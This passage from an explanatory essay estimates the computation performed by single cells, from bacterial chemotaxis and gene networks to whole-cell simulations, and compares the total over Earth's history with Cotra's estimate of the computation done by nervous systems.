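4. Another enzyme, CheZ, keeps removing phosphate from CheY, so the level of the messenger quickly follows any change in CheA.

More attractant therefore means less active CheA, less CheY with phosphate and fewer tumbles. The receptors also amplify the signal. They work in groups of 10 to 20 pairs that switch on and off together (*Chemotactic response and adaptation dynamics in Escherichia coli*, 2010), so a few extra molecules of attractant can switch off a whole group.

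### A memory of a few seconds

With these four steps alone, the cell would respond to the amount of food around it, but it needs to detect whether that amount is increasing. Two more enzymes make this possible. CheR adds chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, and CheB removes them. Methyl groups make a receptor more likely to activate CheA, so they counteract the effect of an attractant.

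*Effect of receptor cooperativity on methylation dynamics in bacterial chemotaxis* (2022) gives the probability that a group of receptors is active as:

p = 1 / (1 + e^F)

F is the energy difference between the active and inactive states. Attractant raises F and methyl groups lower it. *Path Weight Sampling* (2022) describes how the number of methyl groups on the group, m, changes over time:

dm/dt = (1 − p) × k_R − p × k_B

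Here k_R is the rate at which CheR adds methyl groups to inactive receptors, and k_B is the rate at which CheB removes them from active ones. The number of methyl groups stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens when p = k_R / (k_R + k_B). This expression doesn't include the concentration of attractant, so the cell's receptors return to the same level of activity whatever the concentration is, as long as it stays constant.

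Suppose k_R is 0.1 methyl groups per second and k_B is 0.2, both made-up values. The receptors then settle at p = 1/3. If the cell swims into a richer patch and p drops to 0.1, the equation gives 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.07, so the receptor group gains 0.07 methyl groups per second. As they accumulate, p rises back towards 1/3. If the cell swims into a poorer patch and p jumps to 0.6, the receptor group loses methyl groups until p falls back to 1/3.

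Because this correction is slow, the number of methyl groups reflects the concentration of a few seconds ago, while the attractant on the receptors reflects the concentration now. CheA's activity depends on the difference. The kinase responds to a change in about 0.05 seconds but takes about 10 seconds to adapt, according to Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*. A later paper by the same group, *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2025), uses a formula for the response that amounts to this:

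change in CheA activity = −gain × (average over the last fraction of a second − average over the last several seconds)

Both averages measure how often attractant molecules reach the receptors, with more weight on recent moments. When the concentration is steady, the averages are equal and the response is zero.

Barkai and Leibler showed that activity returns to normal for a wide range of reaction rates, provided that the rate of adding and removing methyl groups depends only on how active the receptors are. A cell can therefore have somewhat too much or too little of an enzyme and still adapt correctly.

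### Computation by gene networks

Chemotaxis changes what a cell does within a second, using proteins it already has. Gene networks change which proteins the cell makes, and this takes minutes or hours.

A classic example is the lac operon, a group of three neighbouring genes in *E. coli*. One codes for a transporter that brings in lactose, the sugar in milk, and another codes for an enzyme that splits it. Glucose is a better food and these proteins take a lot of resources to make, so the cell makes them in large amounts only if it has lactose and lacks glucose.

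Two proteins that attach to the DNA near these genes produce this behaviour. The lac repressor blocks the genes until a sugar derived from lactose binds to it and causes it to detach from the DNA. The other protein, CRP, helps the cell start copying the genes, but only after binding cyclic AMP, which is plentiful when glucose is scarce.

| Lactose | Glucose | Lac repressor | CRP | Genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
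| Absent | Present | Blocks the genes | Inactive | Off |
| Absent | Absent | Blocks the genes | Active | Off |
| Present | Present | Lets go | Inactive | Nearly off |
| Present | Absent | Lets go | Active | On |

The operon works like a logic gate, a circuit that combines true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. Its output is true when lactose is present and glucose is absent.

It also stores information about the past. Suppose that a cell divides every 35 minutes, which dilutes its proteins by about 2 percent a minute, and that the genes make 20 units of enzyme a minute when they are on. A simulation could update the amount of enzyme once a minute:

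new amount = old amount + 20 × (1 if on, 0 if off) − 0.02 × old amount

Starting with no enzyme, the cell has about 500 units after 35 minutes and levels off at 1,000, where production equals dilution. If glucose then arrives, production stops and the amount per cell halves with each division. For several generations, the cell's descendants have leftover enzyme that lets them start using lactose sooner if it returns.

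Each update takes four arithmetic operations. *E. coli* has about 4,300 genes, and many have more complicated controls, so ten operations per gene is a more cautious estimate. Updating all of them once a minute would take about 700 FLOP/s. Even very elaborate gene networks can take little compute to model, because they change slowly.

Cells aren't limited to simple gates. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* notes that chemical reactions can in principle carry out any computation, including that of any neural network. But we can't estimate from this how much computation a cell actually performs.

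### The cost of a signalling model

One way to estimate a cell's computation is to count the arithmetic needed to run a model of its signalling. For chemotaxis, about ten variables are enough. *Perfect and near perfect adaptation in a model of bacterial chemotaxis* divides the pathway into three processes: attractant binding to receptors, the addition and removal of methyl groups, and the transfer of phosphate to CheA, CheB and CheY. A model therefore needs variables for the concentration of attractant, the activity and methylation of the main types of receptor, the amount of each of the three proteins that carries phosphate, and the state of the motors.

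Runs last about a second, so ten updates a second are enough to follow the decision to tumble, although they are slightly too coarse for the kinase's 0.05-second response. Each update of a variable takes roughly ten operations. The total is:

10 variables × 10 updates per second × 10 operations = 10^3 FLOP/s

Other numbers would also be reasonable. *E. coli* has on the order of 10,000 receptors, and modelling each one separately at the same rate would take about 10^6 FLOP/s. Most of that computation would be unnecessary, because receptors in a group switch together and the motors respond to the total. However, ten variables leave out nearly everything else the cell does, such as sensing phosphate, salt and other conditions. Most of these other sensors work by switching genes, so they need updating only about once a minute. Including the whole gene network would roughly double the estimate.

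### Measured information flow

Another approach is to measure how much information the cell uses. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A cell would need about one bit per run, or one bit per second, to determine before each decision whether the concentration was rising or falling.

Mattingly and colleagues measured how much *E. coli* gets. They couldn't simply look for a correlation between a cell's swimming and the concentration around it, because a swimming cell causes the changes it encounters. Even a cell with no sense of smell would show such a correlation. They therefore measured only the influence of the signal on the cell, in three parts:

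- They tracked freely swimming cells to find out what changes in concentration a cell encounters.
- They held 442 cells still, raised and lowered the attractant by 10 percent, and recorded each cell's response using fluorescent labels on CheY and CheZ.
- They kept the concentration constant for 262 cells and recorded how much the kinase's activity fluctuated anyway.

Putting these together gave an information rate of 0.22 bits per second multiplied by the square of the gradient's steepness (per millimetre). That is about 0.002 bits per second in a gentle gradient of 0.1 per millimetre, and about 0.035 in the steepest gradient they used for swimming tests, 0.4 per millimetre. The rate is roughly a hundredth of a bit per second, a hundred times less than a cell would need to determine which way it was going.

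Yet the cells still make progress. The group derived the fastest speed at which a cell with a given information rate could climb a gradient:

maximum climbing speed / swimming speed = F × √(I × ln 2 / (12 × D))

In this formula, I is the information rate in bits per second and D measures how quickly random jostling turns the cell. F is between 0 and 1, depends on how the cell runs and tumbles, and is about 0.53 for a typical *E. coli*. A hundredth of a bit per second is enough to climb at about 6 percent of swimming speed. Because of the square root, a cell with a hundredth of the information can climb a tenth as fast. Real cells climbed at about 66 percent of the maximum speed their information allowed.

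Bacteria waste most of the information available outside the cell. In 2025 experiments with aspartate, the molecules reaching the receptors carried about a hundred times more information than the kinase's activity did. The kinase captured at best about 1.4 percent of the available information in very shallow gradients, and about 10 percent in the steepest gradient. Noise inside the cell destroys the rest. This contradicts a view that biologists had held since 1977, when Howard Berg and Edward Purcell argued that bacteria sense about as accurately as physics allows.

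Endres calls the work compelling but suggests that bacteria may not need the extra information. In the group's simulations, an ideal cell that used all of it drifted only a few times faster, and in an earlier model by Brumley and colleagues, noise had little effect on performance. He also notes that the result relies mainly on information theory and that detailed biochemical simulations would be a good test.

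Calculating the most that the receptors could transmit gives a higher figure. *An Investigation of the Channel Capacity of Bacterial Chemotactic Sensors* (2026) treats a group of receptors as a switch with two states, so one reading conveys at most one bit. If the kinase's response time allows 20 independent readings a second, the maximum is 20 bits per second for each group, about 2,000 times the measured rate. A real cell would reach this maximum only if its surroundings varied in the most informative way and its receptors had no noise.

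Bits don't convert to FLOP at a fixed rate, and information flow is a poor measure of computation for any system that computes a lot to produce a short output. A fast typist produces perhaps ten bits of new text per second, while the typist's brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s by Cotra's estimate. Counting one bit as one operation would give *E. coli* a hundredth of a FLOP/s, which is 100,000 times less than the signalling model gives, and would put the human brain only about a thousand times ahead of a bacterium.

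### Simulating a whole cell

Simulating a whole cell gives much higher figures. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated the full life cycle of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that researchers reduced to fewer than 500 genes. The simulation covers about 105 minutes of growth, DNA copying and division. It models the cell's DNA, proteins, RNA and membrane in three dimensions, and averages over the motion of individual molecules instead of following every atom. Simulated cells divided, on average, within two minutes of the time real ones take, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*.

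The team ran 50 simulations in about 15,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), as reported in the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026). That is 300 GPU-hours per cell. Assuming that each processor had a top speed of about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is typical of high-end graphics processors from the early 2020s, gives a rough upper limit on the computation used:

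300 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s ≈ 2 × 10^19 FLOP per cell cycle

2 × 10^19 FLOP / 6,300 seconds of the cell's life ≈ 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s

Simulations rarely use a processor's full speed. If this one used a tenth of it, the figure would be 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Both figures are close to the 10^15 FLOP/s that Cotra uses for a human brain, even though JCVI-syn3A can't swim and does far less sensing than *E. coli*. *E. coli* also has about 30 times the volume, so simulating it would take up to 10^17 FLOP/s if the computation required grows in proportion to volume.

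The compute required depends heavily on the level of detail. An earlier model of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a parasite with 525 genes, divided the cell's machinery into 28 modules and updated each one every simulated second. A run took ten hours on 128 processor cores, about as long as the real cell takes to divide, according to *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*. At around 10^10 FLOP/s per core, the model used about 10^12 FLOP/s, three orders of magnitude less than the 2026 simulation.

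Simulating a cell in more detail requires far more computation. Molecular dynamics calculates the forces between particles and moves them in tiny time steps. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) describes how to model all of JCVI-syn3A this way, treating small groups of atoms as single particles to make the simulation more manageable. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* (2026) assembled a version of the cell at half its real diameter, with 7,193 proteins and 34,693 small molecules. Assembling a model is much easier than running it for a whole cell cycle.

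A rough calculation shows why. A cell 400 nanometres across has room for about 3 billion atoms. Following each one takes perhaps 1,000 operations per step, with a step every two millionths of a nanosecond:

3 × 10^9 atoms × 10^3 operations × 5 × 10^14 steps per second ≈ 10^27 FLOP/s

That is a hundred times what Cotra assigns to all the nematodes on Earth, and it covers only one of the simplest cells. Whole-cell simulations of this kind of bacterium could therefore take from 10^12 to 10^27 FLOP/s, depending on how much physics they include.

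Little of that physics is signal processing. In the 2026 simulation, for example, simulating the copying of the chromosome nearly doubled the running time until the team moved that work to a dedicated graphics processor. Simulating a long molecule as it moves through a crowded cell takes a lot of computation because a digital computer has to calculate behavior that happens on its own in the cell.

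### Which figure is comparable with Cotra's

| Method | Result for one bacterium | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling model | About 10^3 FLOP/s | Omits most of the cell; depends on the choice of variables |
| Information flow | About 10^-2 bits per second | Omits the work inside the cell; covers one signal in one kind of surroundings |
| Whole-cell simulation | 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s in completed simulations | Includes a lot of physics unrelated to signalling |

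An estimate that adds cells to the neural total should count them the same way Cotra counted neurons. For a nematode, she allows about one operation per second for each of its roughly 7,500 synapses. She therefore counts signalling events and leaves out the chemistry of the vesicles, calcium channels and receptors inside each synapse.

The signalling model is the closest match, because it also counts signal-processing steps and leaves out the molecules behind them. Using a whole-cell simulation for bacteria and Cotra's figure for worms would be badly inconsistent. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and if simulating each one took only as much computation as simulating JCVI-syn3A, the worm's nervous system would need about 10^18 FLOP/s instead of 10^4. Using information flow has the opposite problem, because it would reduce the figures for brains enormously.

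Even the signalling model gives bacteria a high estimate relative to neurons. It assigns 100 FLOP/s to each variable, while Cotra's estimate for a worm assigns about 1 FLOP/s to each synapse. Dividing her total of 10^4 FLOP/s by the worm's 302 neurons gives about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, so a bacterium at 10^3 FLOP/s would do about as much computation as 30 neurons. That is hard to believe, because a neuron is itself a cell with receptors, kinases and a gene network.

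One way to remove the mismatch is to count the bacterium as strictly as the worm. About ten interactions at 1 FLOP/s each would total 10 FLOP/s. The other way is to count the worm as generously as the bacterium, at 100 FLOP/s per synapse, which would give its nervous system about 10^6 FLOP/s. Elsewhere in her report, Cotra allows 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP/s for each parameter of an artificial neural network, so both 1 and 100 FLOP/s are within a range she considers plausible.

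Either way, a nematode's nervous system does roughly a thousand times as much computation as a bacterium. The figure of 10^3 FLOP/s is best treated as a high estimate if the total for neurons stays at 10^41 FLOP. An estimate strictly consistent with that total could be a hundred times lower.

The same caution applies to the worm's other cells. An adult *C. elegans* has about 650 cells that aren't neurons, excluding eggs and sperm. Together they would perform about 65 times as much computation as Cotra assigns to its nervous system at 10^3 FLOP/s each, but only about two thirds as much at 10 FLOP/s each. Non-neural computation in animals could therefore be a minor correction or the largest part of the total, depending on which convention one uses.

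### Evidence of learning in single cells

A model of chemotaxis might underestimate the computation in cells that can do more than follow a fixed rule. Some biologists argue that single cells can learn, though the evidence is better for simple kinds of learning than for complicated ones. Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. Associative learning links two stimuli, as when Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at the sound of a bell. According to *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021), biologists for most of the last century accepted that cells could habituate but doubted that they could form associations.

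*Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped pond organism about a millimetre long, is the oldest example. In the early 1900s, Herbert Jennings found that a *Stentor* exposed to irritating particles first bends away, then reverses the beating of its cilia, then contracts, and finally detaches and swims away. Reynierse and Walsh failed to reproduce this in 1967, but they used a different species that swims more readily. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena tested Jennings's species in 2019 and found the sequence, although individual cells varied a lot and often skipped steps.

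A fixed sequence of reactions requires the cell to keep track of what it has already done, but it isn't necessarily learning. *Stentor* also comes to ignore harmless touches, and this habituation is better evidence of learning. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* describes experiments in which habituation involved sudden changes in the cell's state.

The evidence for learning in the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* has been harder to dismiss. It grows into a single cell with many nuclei, big enough to see without a microscope. *Thoughts from the forest floor* reviews experiments in which slime moulds had to cross a bridge coated with quinine, a bitter repellent, to reach food. They were reluctant at first, but became much less so over five days. Slime moulds that had got used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa, which tiredness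 or a general loss of sensitivity would not explain. The learned response also persisted when one slime mould fused with another.

These results are convincing evidence of habituation in *Physarum*, but they don't show how it works. The cell might absorb some of the repellent and respond less because of it. That would still count as a memory, but a very simple one.

Associative learning is much more doubtful:

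- *Paramecium*, a swimming single-celled organism, seemed to learn to avoid a vibration after researchers paired it with electric shocks. As *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* notes, the experiment didn't rule out that the shocks had simply made the cells more sensitive to everything.
- Early experiments suggested that *Tetrahymena*, a relative of *Paramecium*, could learn to avoid light, but another study failed to replicate them, according to *Learning in a simple biological system*.
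- *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* paired an electric field with a chemical that attracts *Amoeba proteus*. The conditioned movement lasted 44 minutes on average. The same group reported similar behaviour in more than 2,000 cells of three species in *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms*. A replication by a different laboratory would be stronger support.

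In a 2021 review, Loy and colleagues argued that evidence of associative learning in *Paramecium*, *Physarum* and *E. coli* has clear limits and that some of it hasn't replicated. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, reply that such experiments are difficult and that there is no sharp boundary between habituation and more advanced abilities. They also cite simulations in which gene networks showed Pavlovian conditioning. The simulations show that a gene network could form associations, but they don't replace the missing replications in living cells. Gershman and colleagues address *Paramecium* specifically. They revisit Beatrice Gelber's mid-twentieth-century experiments, which she reported as showing Pavlovian conditioning, and argue that her critics' objections are weaker than they seemed at the time.

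Who is right makes little difference to the compute estimate. Habituation needs one slowly changing quantity, much like the number of methyl groups on a bacterium's receptors. Updating it once a second with ten operations would take 10 FLOP/s, or 1 percent of the compute needed for the signalling model. An association between two stimuli might need a few more such quantities.

Chis-Ciure and Levin instead propose measuring a cell's intelligence by how much less work it needs to reach a goal than a random search would. They calculate that, even under cautious assumptions, simple organisms are at least two hundred times as efficient as random search. That is evidence of good problem-solving, but we can't convert it into FLOP/s, because an organism can save work by using a simple rule that takes very little computation.

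A cell's size probably affects the estimate more than its ability to learn. Different parts of a *Stentor* or a *Physarum* sense different things at the same time, so a single set of ten variables can't describe the whole cell. Dividing the cell into 1,000 regions, each with its own signalling model, would bring the estimate to about 10^6 FLOP/s. But cells this large are extremely rare compared with bacteria, so they would change the total for all cells only if they were far more common than anyone thinks.

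## Adding up all cells over the history of life

Bacteria are so numerous that their combined computation probably exceeds Cotra's total for nervous systems by at least four orders of magnitude. The total depends on four quantities:

total operations = cells alive × share that are active × operations per active cell per second × seconds

The signalling model of *E. coli* gives about 10^3 FLOP/s for an active cell, or about 10 FLOP/s under a standard as strict as Cotra's for worms. If life began 3.8 billion years ago, it has existed for about 1.2 × 10^17 seconds. The total also depends on the number of cells and the share that are active, both of which have changed over time.

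### How many cells are alive today

Nearly all cells are bacteria or archaea. In 1998, William Whitman and colleagues estimated that about 5 × 10^30 of them were alive. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) still used that figure, and estimated that there were 2.4 × 10^28 plant cells and between 4 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 animal cells.

More recent counts of bacteria and archaea come to about 10^30. Most of the difference comes from the sediment under the seafloor, where Whitman's team estimated there were about 3 × 10^30 cells. Their samples came from places that weren't typical of the ocean. *Global distribution of microbial abundance and biomass in subseafloor sediment* (Kallmeyer, Pockalny and colleagues, 2012) found that the number of cells varies between sites by about five orders of magnitude and depends strongly on the distance from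 land and on how quickly sediment builds up. After allowing for both, the paper estimated 2.9 × 10^29 cells, about a tenth of the earlier figure.

The table below combines this with estimates for other habitats. The underground figures come from a count by Magnabosco and colleagues, reported in *Paleo-Rock-Hosted Life on Earth and the Search on Mars*. The land figure comes from *From dividing to dormant* (Guigard, Bal and colleagues, 2026).

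| Habitat | Bacteria and archaea |
|---|---|
| Under the continents | 2–6 × 10^29 |
| Sediment under the seafloor | 3 × 10^29 |
| Crust under the ocean | 2 × 10^29 |
| Soil and land surface | About 10^29 |
| Ocean water | About 1.2 × 10^29 |
| Total | About 0.9–1.3 × 10^30 |

### How many of them are active

About four fifths of these cells live underground, where food is so scarce that most do very little. Energy use is a rough guide to how much a cell is doing. According to *Sources and Fluxes of Organic Carbon and Energy to Microorganisms*, bacteria in laboratory cultures need about 2 × 10^-15 watts each to stay alive, while most cells in marine sediment use between 10^-20 and 10^-16 watts.

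Bradley, Arndt and colleagues (2020), in *Widespread energy limitation to life in global subseafloor sediments*, estimate that the microbes in this sediment use 37.3 gigawatts in total, about as much as a few dozen large power stations produce. Dividing that by 2.9 × 10^29 cells gives roughly 10^-19 watts per cell, some 15,000 times less than a laboratory cell needs. (The average is approximate, because the two studies didn't cover exactly the same sediment.)

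Many underground cells are also dormant. *Evolution with a seed bank* notes that in the deep biosphere, spores are as common as ordinary cells and the living material may replace itself only about once in a thousand years. Sequencing has detected very little genetic divergence within lineages there, so these populations may hardly be evolving. They make up most of the world's cells but probably contribute little to computation or evolution.

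The share of active cells at the surface is less certain. An earlier review estimated that 80 percent of soil cells are inactive on average. Guigard and colleagues searched for newer measurements and screened 1,658 articles, but about 91 percent lacked the information needed to calculate the active share. The results from the rest conflicted on which habitats are most active, partly because each method detects a different kind of activity. Some methods detect cells that are copying their DNA, while others detect cells that are respiring or making proteins, and a cell can do one without the others.

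None of these methods measures signal processing, which is what matters here. Bradley (2025) points out in *Microbial dormancy as an ecological and biogeochemical regulator on Earth* that some dormant microbes keep their sensors working so that they can wake up when conditions improve. A dormant cell might therefore perform a few operations an hour instead of none.

A reasonable estimate is that 10 percent of cells are active. If a fifth of soil cells, half of ocean cells and no underground cells are active, there are about 8 × 10^28 active cells, or 7 percent of the total. If all ocean cells are active, the share rises to about 13 percent.

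### How many cells lived in the past

The microbial population was probably smaller for most of history than it is now. The estimates in McMahon and Parnell's *The Deep History of Earth's Biomass* add up to 9 to 39 billion tonnes of carbon in living things between 2 billion and 400 million years ago, before plants covered the land. Today, living things other than plants contain 48 to 234 billion tonnes. If the average cell contained about as much carbon then as it does now, the population was about a fifth of today's, or 2 × 10^29 cells.

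That could be too low, because it depends on a deliberately cautious assumption. McMahon and Parnell had little evidence about ancient life under the continents, so they assumed there was only a tenth as much as today. Even so, they conclude that life underground outweighed life at the surface by up to 15 times. Most cells were probably as inactive then as they are now, which supports using an active share of 10 percent for both periods.

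The population was smaller still before photosynthesis evolved. Without energy from sunlight, the biosphere was between a thousand and a million times less productive than today's, according to BioNumbers' *Productivity of the biosphere before it was powered by the sun*. This makes little difference to the total. If life produced almost nothing for its first billion years, the computation before neurons would fall by only about a third.

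Another way to estimate past life is to count every cell that has ever lived. In Live Science's *More than duodecillion cells have existed on Earth in its history*, the geochemist Peter Crockford explains how he and his colleagues did this. They began with primary production, the process by which organisms such as plants and algae turn carbon dioxide into living material. The mix of oxygen isotopes in sulfate from ancient salt deposits is evidence of how much primary production was happening when the salt formed.

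Crockford's team estimated that organisms have taken up about 10^20 tonnes of carbon since life began. They used the present ratio of cells to primary production to convert this into an estimate that between 10^39 and 10^40 cells have ever lived.

This agrees fairly well with the population figures. A population of 2 × 10^29 for the 3.2 billion years before neurons, and 10^30 for the 600 million years since, adds up to about 4 × 10^46 cell-seconds (one cell living for one second). Dividing this by 10^39 to 10^40 cells gives an average life of six weeks to fifteen months. *The metabolic rate of the biosphere and its components* (Hoehler, Mankel and colleagues, 2023) estimates that living material replaces itself about 8.5 times a year in ocean water and 2.3 times a year in soil, but only once a century in deep marine sediment. An average of six weeks to fifteen months is plausible for a mixture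 of the three.

Estimates of the number of cells that ever lived could still be wrong by a large factor, because fast-growing communities can greatly change the total. *Mesophilic microorganisms build terrestrial mats analogous to Precambrian microbial jungles* estimates that cells divide about five times a day in microbial mats like those that grew on land before plants. If such mats had covered all the continents, they would have produced between 7 × 10^25 and 10^28 new cells a day. At the higher rate, they would have produced 10^40 cells over three billion years, which equals Crockford's team's upper estimate for all life. Mats covering only a thousandth of the land would have produced a thousandth as many.

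### How little each cell would have to do

A useful first step is to work out how much computation per cell would match the total for nervous systems. In round numbers, 10^30 cells living for 10^17 seconds add up to 10^47 cell-seconds. Therefore:

10^41 operations / 10^47 cell-seconds = 10^-6 operations per cell per second

That is one operation every million seconds, or one every 11 or 12 days.

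This calculation overestimates bacterial activity because it assumes that today's population has always existed and that every cell is active. If we account for the smaller past population and assume that 10 percent of cells were active, there were about 4 × 10^45 active cell-seconds. Each active cell would then have to perform one operation about every 11 hours, whereas an *E. coli* cell decides whether to tumble about once a second.

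The estimate of all the cells that ever lived leads to a similar conclusion. If there were between 10^39 and 10^40 of them, each would have to perform only 10 to 100 operations in its lifetime to match Cotra's total.

Raising the estimate for neurons doesn't change this result much. Suppose Cotra's figure for each synapse is a hundred times too low, so that nervous systems performed 10^43 FLOP. Active cells would still match that total if each performed one operation every six or seven minutes. It would be very hard to define an operation so that the firing of a synapse counts but a swimming bacterium performs fewer than ten operations an hour.

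### A worked total

The next table starts with 10^3 FLOP/s per cell and applies three discounts in turn. It uses 2 × 10^29 cells for the 10^17 seconds before neurons, and 10^30 cells for the 1.9 × 10^16 seconds since then. All figures in the table are in FLOP.

| Cells counted | Before neurons | Since neurons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bacteria and archaea | 2 × 10^49 | 1.9 × 10^49 | 3.9 × 10^49 |
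| Only the 10 percent that are active | 2 × 10^48 | 1.9 × 10^48 | 3.9 × 10^48 |
| Only the 10 percent of those with signalling like that of *E. coli* | 2 × 10^47 | 1.9 × 10^47 | 3.9 × 10^47 |
| Each group of 100 identical cells counted once | 2 × 10^45 | 1.9 × 10^45 | 3.9 × 10^45 |

About half of the total comes from before the first neurons, because that period was five times as long as the period since but had about a fifth as many cells. The share is more than half if McMahon and Parnell's cautious assumption about life under the continents is too low.

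The tenfold discount for signalling is a guess. Many bacteria can't swim and so have no use for chemotaxis, but nobody has counted what share of the world's cells they make up. These bacteria still switch genes on and off in response to their surroundings. In *E. coli*, modelling the gene network alone would take about 700 FLOP/s, nearly as much as modelling chemotaxis, so the discount may be too large.

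The discount for identical cells raises a harder question. After seven divisions, a bacterium has more than a hundred descendants, most of them genetically identical. If they are all responding to the same food in the same drop of water, it may seem wrong to count their computation a hundred times.

Whether to apply this discount depends on the purpose of the total. If it is meant to measure the work living things performed, each cell counts, because each carried out its own operations. Landenmark and colleagues count identical cells in full for a similar reason, arguing that every organism interacts with its surroundings in its own way. Flemming and Wuertz (2019), in *Bacteria and archaea on Earth and their abundance in biofilms*, add that cells in a biofilm, a layer of microbes stuck to one another or to a surface, are much more organised than cells living alone. Neighbours with the same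 DNA may be doing different jobs.

The discount makes more sense if the aim is to estimate the compute needed to replay evolution, because a simulation could run one cell and apply the result to all its copies. The discount could even be much larger. *A census-based estimate of Earth's bacterial and archaeal diversity* (Louca, Mazel and colleagues, 2019) uses more than 1.7 billion gene sequences from 492 studies to estimate that there are about 10^6 types of bacteria and archaea. *More support for Earth's massive microbiome* (Lennon and Locey, 2020) reanalyses the data and argues for 10^12 or more. Simulating one cell of each type for the whole history of life would take only about 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP, much less than Cotra's total.

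But one cell per type is far too few, because natural selection works on differences between individuals of the same type, and a useful mutation may appear in only one cell out of billions. Discounting identical bacteria but not nearly identical worms would also be inconsistent. *C. elegans* mostly fertilises itself, so its offspring are nearly identical, yet Cotra counts every nematode separately.

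The best estimate of the work performed therefore leaves out the discount for identical cells and comes to 4 × 10^47 FLOP, about 4 million times Cotra's total for nervous systems. At the stricter rate of 10 FLOP/s per cell, the estimate falls to 4 × 10^45 FLOP, about 40,000 times her total. With both the stricter rate and the discount, it is 4 × 10^43 FLOP, still 400 times her total.

Plants and animals add to the computation performed since neurons evolved. Hoehler and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the world's plant material is metabolically active. If the same fraction of plant cells is active, there are about 8 × 10^27 active plant cells. At 10^3 FLOP/s each, that many cells would have performed about 10^47 FLOP over 400 million years, roughly half as much as bacteria and archaea performed over the last 600 million years.

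Animals have far fewer cells, but even these could perform more computation than neurons. About 10^26 animal cells at 10^3 FLOP/s for 600 million years would come to about 2 × 10^45 FLOP, or 2 × 10^43 FLOP at the strict rate. These totals are much larger than the total for neurons because most animal cells are in larger animals, whose neurons make up a much smaller share of the body than a nematode's do. At the strict rate, a nematode's other cells perform only about two thirds as much computation as its neurons, but Cotra's 10^21 nematodes have only about 10^24 cells in total.

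### Counting copied letters instead

The signalling estimate depends on a model of one bacterium. People who have tried to estimate evolution's total compute have suggested counting cell divisions, letters of DNA copied into RNA, or amino acids joined into proteins, none of which requires such a model. Some of them expect this activity to far exceed the computation in brains.

Landenmark and colleagues made the best-known attempt to count copied DNA letters. They first estimated the amount of DNA in the world by multiplying the number of cells in each major group of organisms by the group's average genome size. The total was 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs, each a letter and its partner on the opposite strand. Plants account for about two thirds of this, because their genomes are on average almost two thousand times as long as those of bacteria and archaea.

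They checked this total against measured concentrations of DNA in soil and water, which suggest about 10^37 base pairs in each, and against the amount of organic carbon on Earth, which gives an estimate of 5.9 × 10^37. Using the lower modern count of bacteria reduces the total only to about 4 × 10^37, because plants contribute so much of it. The total therefore seems accurate to within a factor of a few.

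The next step is much weaker. RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, moves along the DNA at between 18 and 42 letters a second. Landenmark and colleagues took 30 as a typical speed and multiplied it by the number of base pairs:

5.3 × 10^37 base pairs × 30 per second ≈ 1.6 × 10^39 letters per second

The paper's main text gives about 10^39, but the abstract mentions only speeds "exceeding" 10^24. The two are technically consistent, but someone who read only the abstract would get a figure fifteen orders of magnitude lower.

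Landenmark and colleagues give 10^39 as the speed cells could reach if they transcribed all their DNA at once. They note that even well-fed *E. coli* transcribes only about a quarter of its genes, and that cells in nature probably transcribe much less.

A more serious problem is that 30 letters per second is the speed of one polymerase, not a rate for each letter of DNA. A polymerase working on a gene of 3,000 letters copies 30 letters in a second. Multiplying the gene's length by that speed gives 90,000 letters per second, which would require a separate polymerase to start from every letter at the same time. That is impossible because each polymerase covers about 40 letters.

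A better method is to multiply the speed of one polymerase, 30 letters a second, by the number of polymerases at work. A fast-growing *E. coli* cell might have about 1,000 of them copying DNA at any moment, which gives 30,000 letters a second. Multiplying the speed by the 4.6 million letters of the genome instead gives about 140 million, which is 4,600 times as many.

By the same method, 10^29 active bacteria and archaea worldwide, with 1,000 working polymerases each, would copy about 3 × 10^33 letters a second. If an active plant cell has 10,000 working polymerases, plants would add about 2 × 10^33. The sum is about 5 × 10^33, some 300,000 times less than Landenmark and colleagues' figure. Allowing for smaller populations in the past, cells would have copied about 1.5 × 10^50 letters since life began. The number of working polymerases is a rough assumption that describes fast-growing cells,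 and most wild cells don't grow quickly.

### Estimating how many amino acids cells have joined

Primary production makes it possible to check how quickly wild cells grow. Proteins contain carbon, so the amount of carbon that organisms build into their bodies each year limits how much new protein they can make. The calculation has four steps:

1. According to Hoehler and colleagues, organisms that live by photosynthesis take up between 220 and 340 billion tonnes of carbon a year. The middle of that range is 280 billion tonnes.
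2. These organisms burn about 60 percent of it for their own energy. The rest, about 110 billion tonnes, is available for growth.
3. A little over half of this growth happens in the ocean, mostly in microbes, which keep about half of their carbon in protein. Land plants consist largely of cellulose and might keep only 5 percent in protein. Altogether, about 30 billion tonnes of carbon a year goes into protein.
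4. An average amino acid has about five carbon atoms, so 60 grams of carbon is enough for 6 × 10^23 amino acids. Thirty billion tonnes is enough for 3 × 10^38 amino acids a year, or 10^31 a second.

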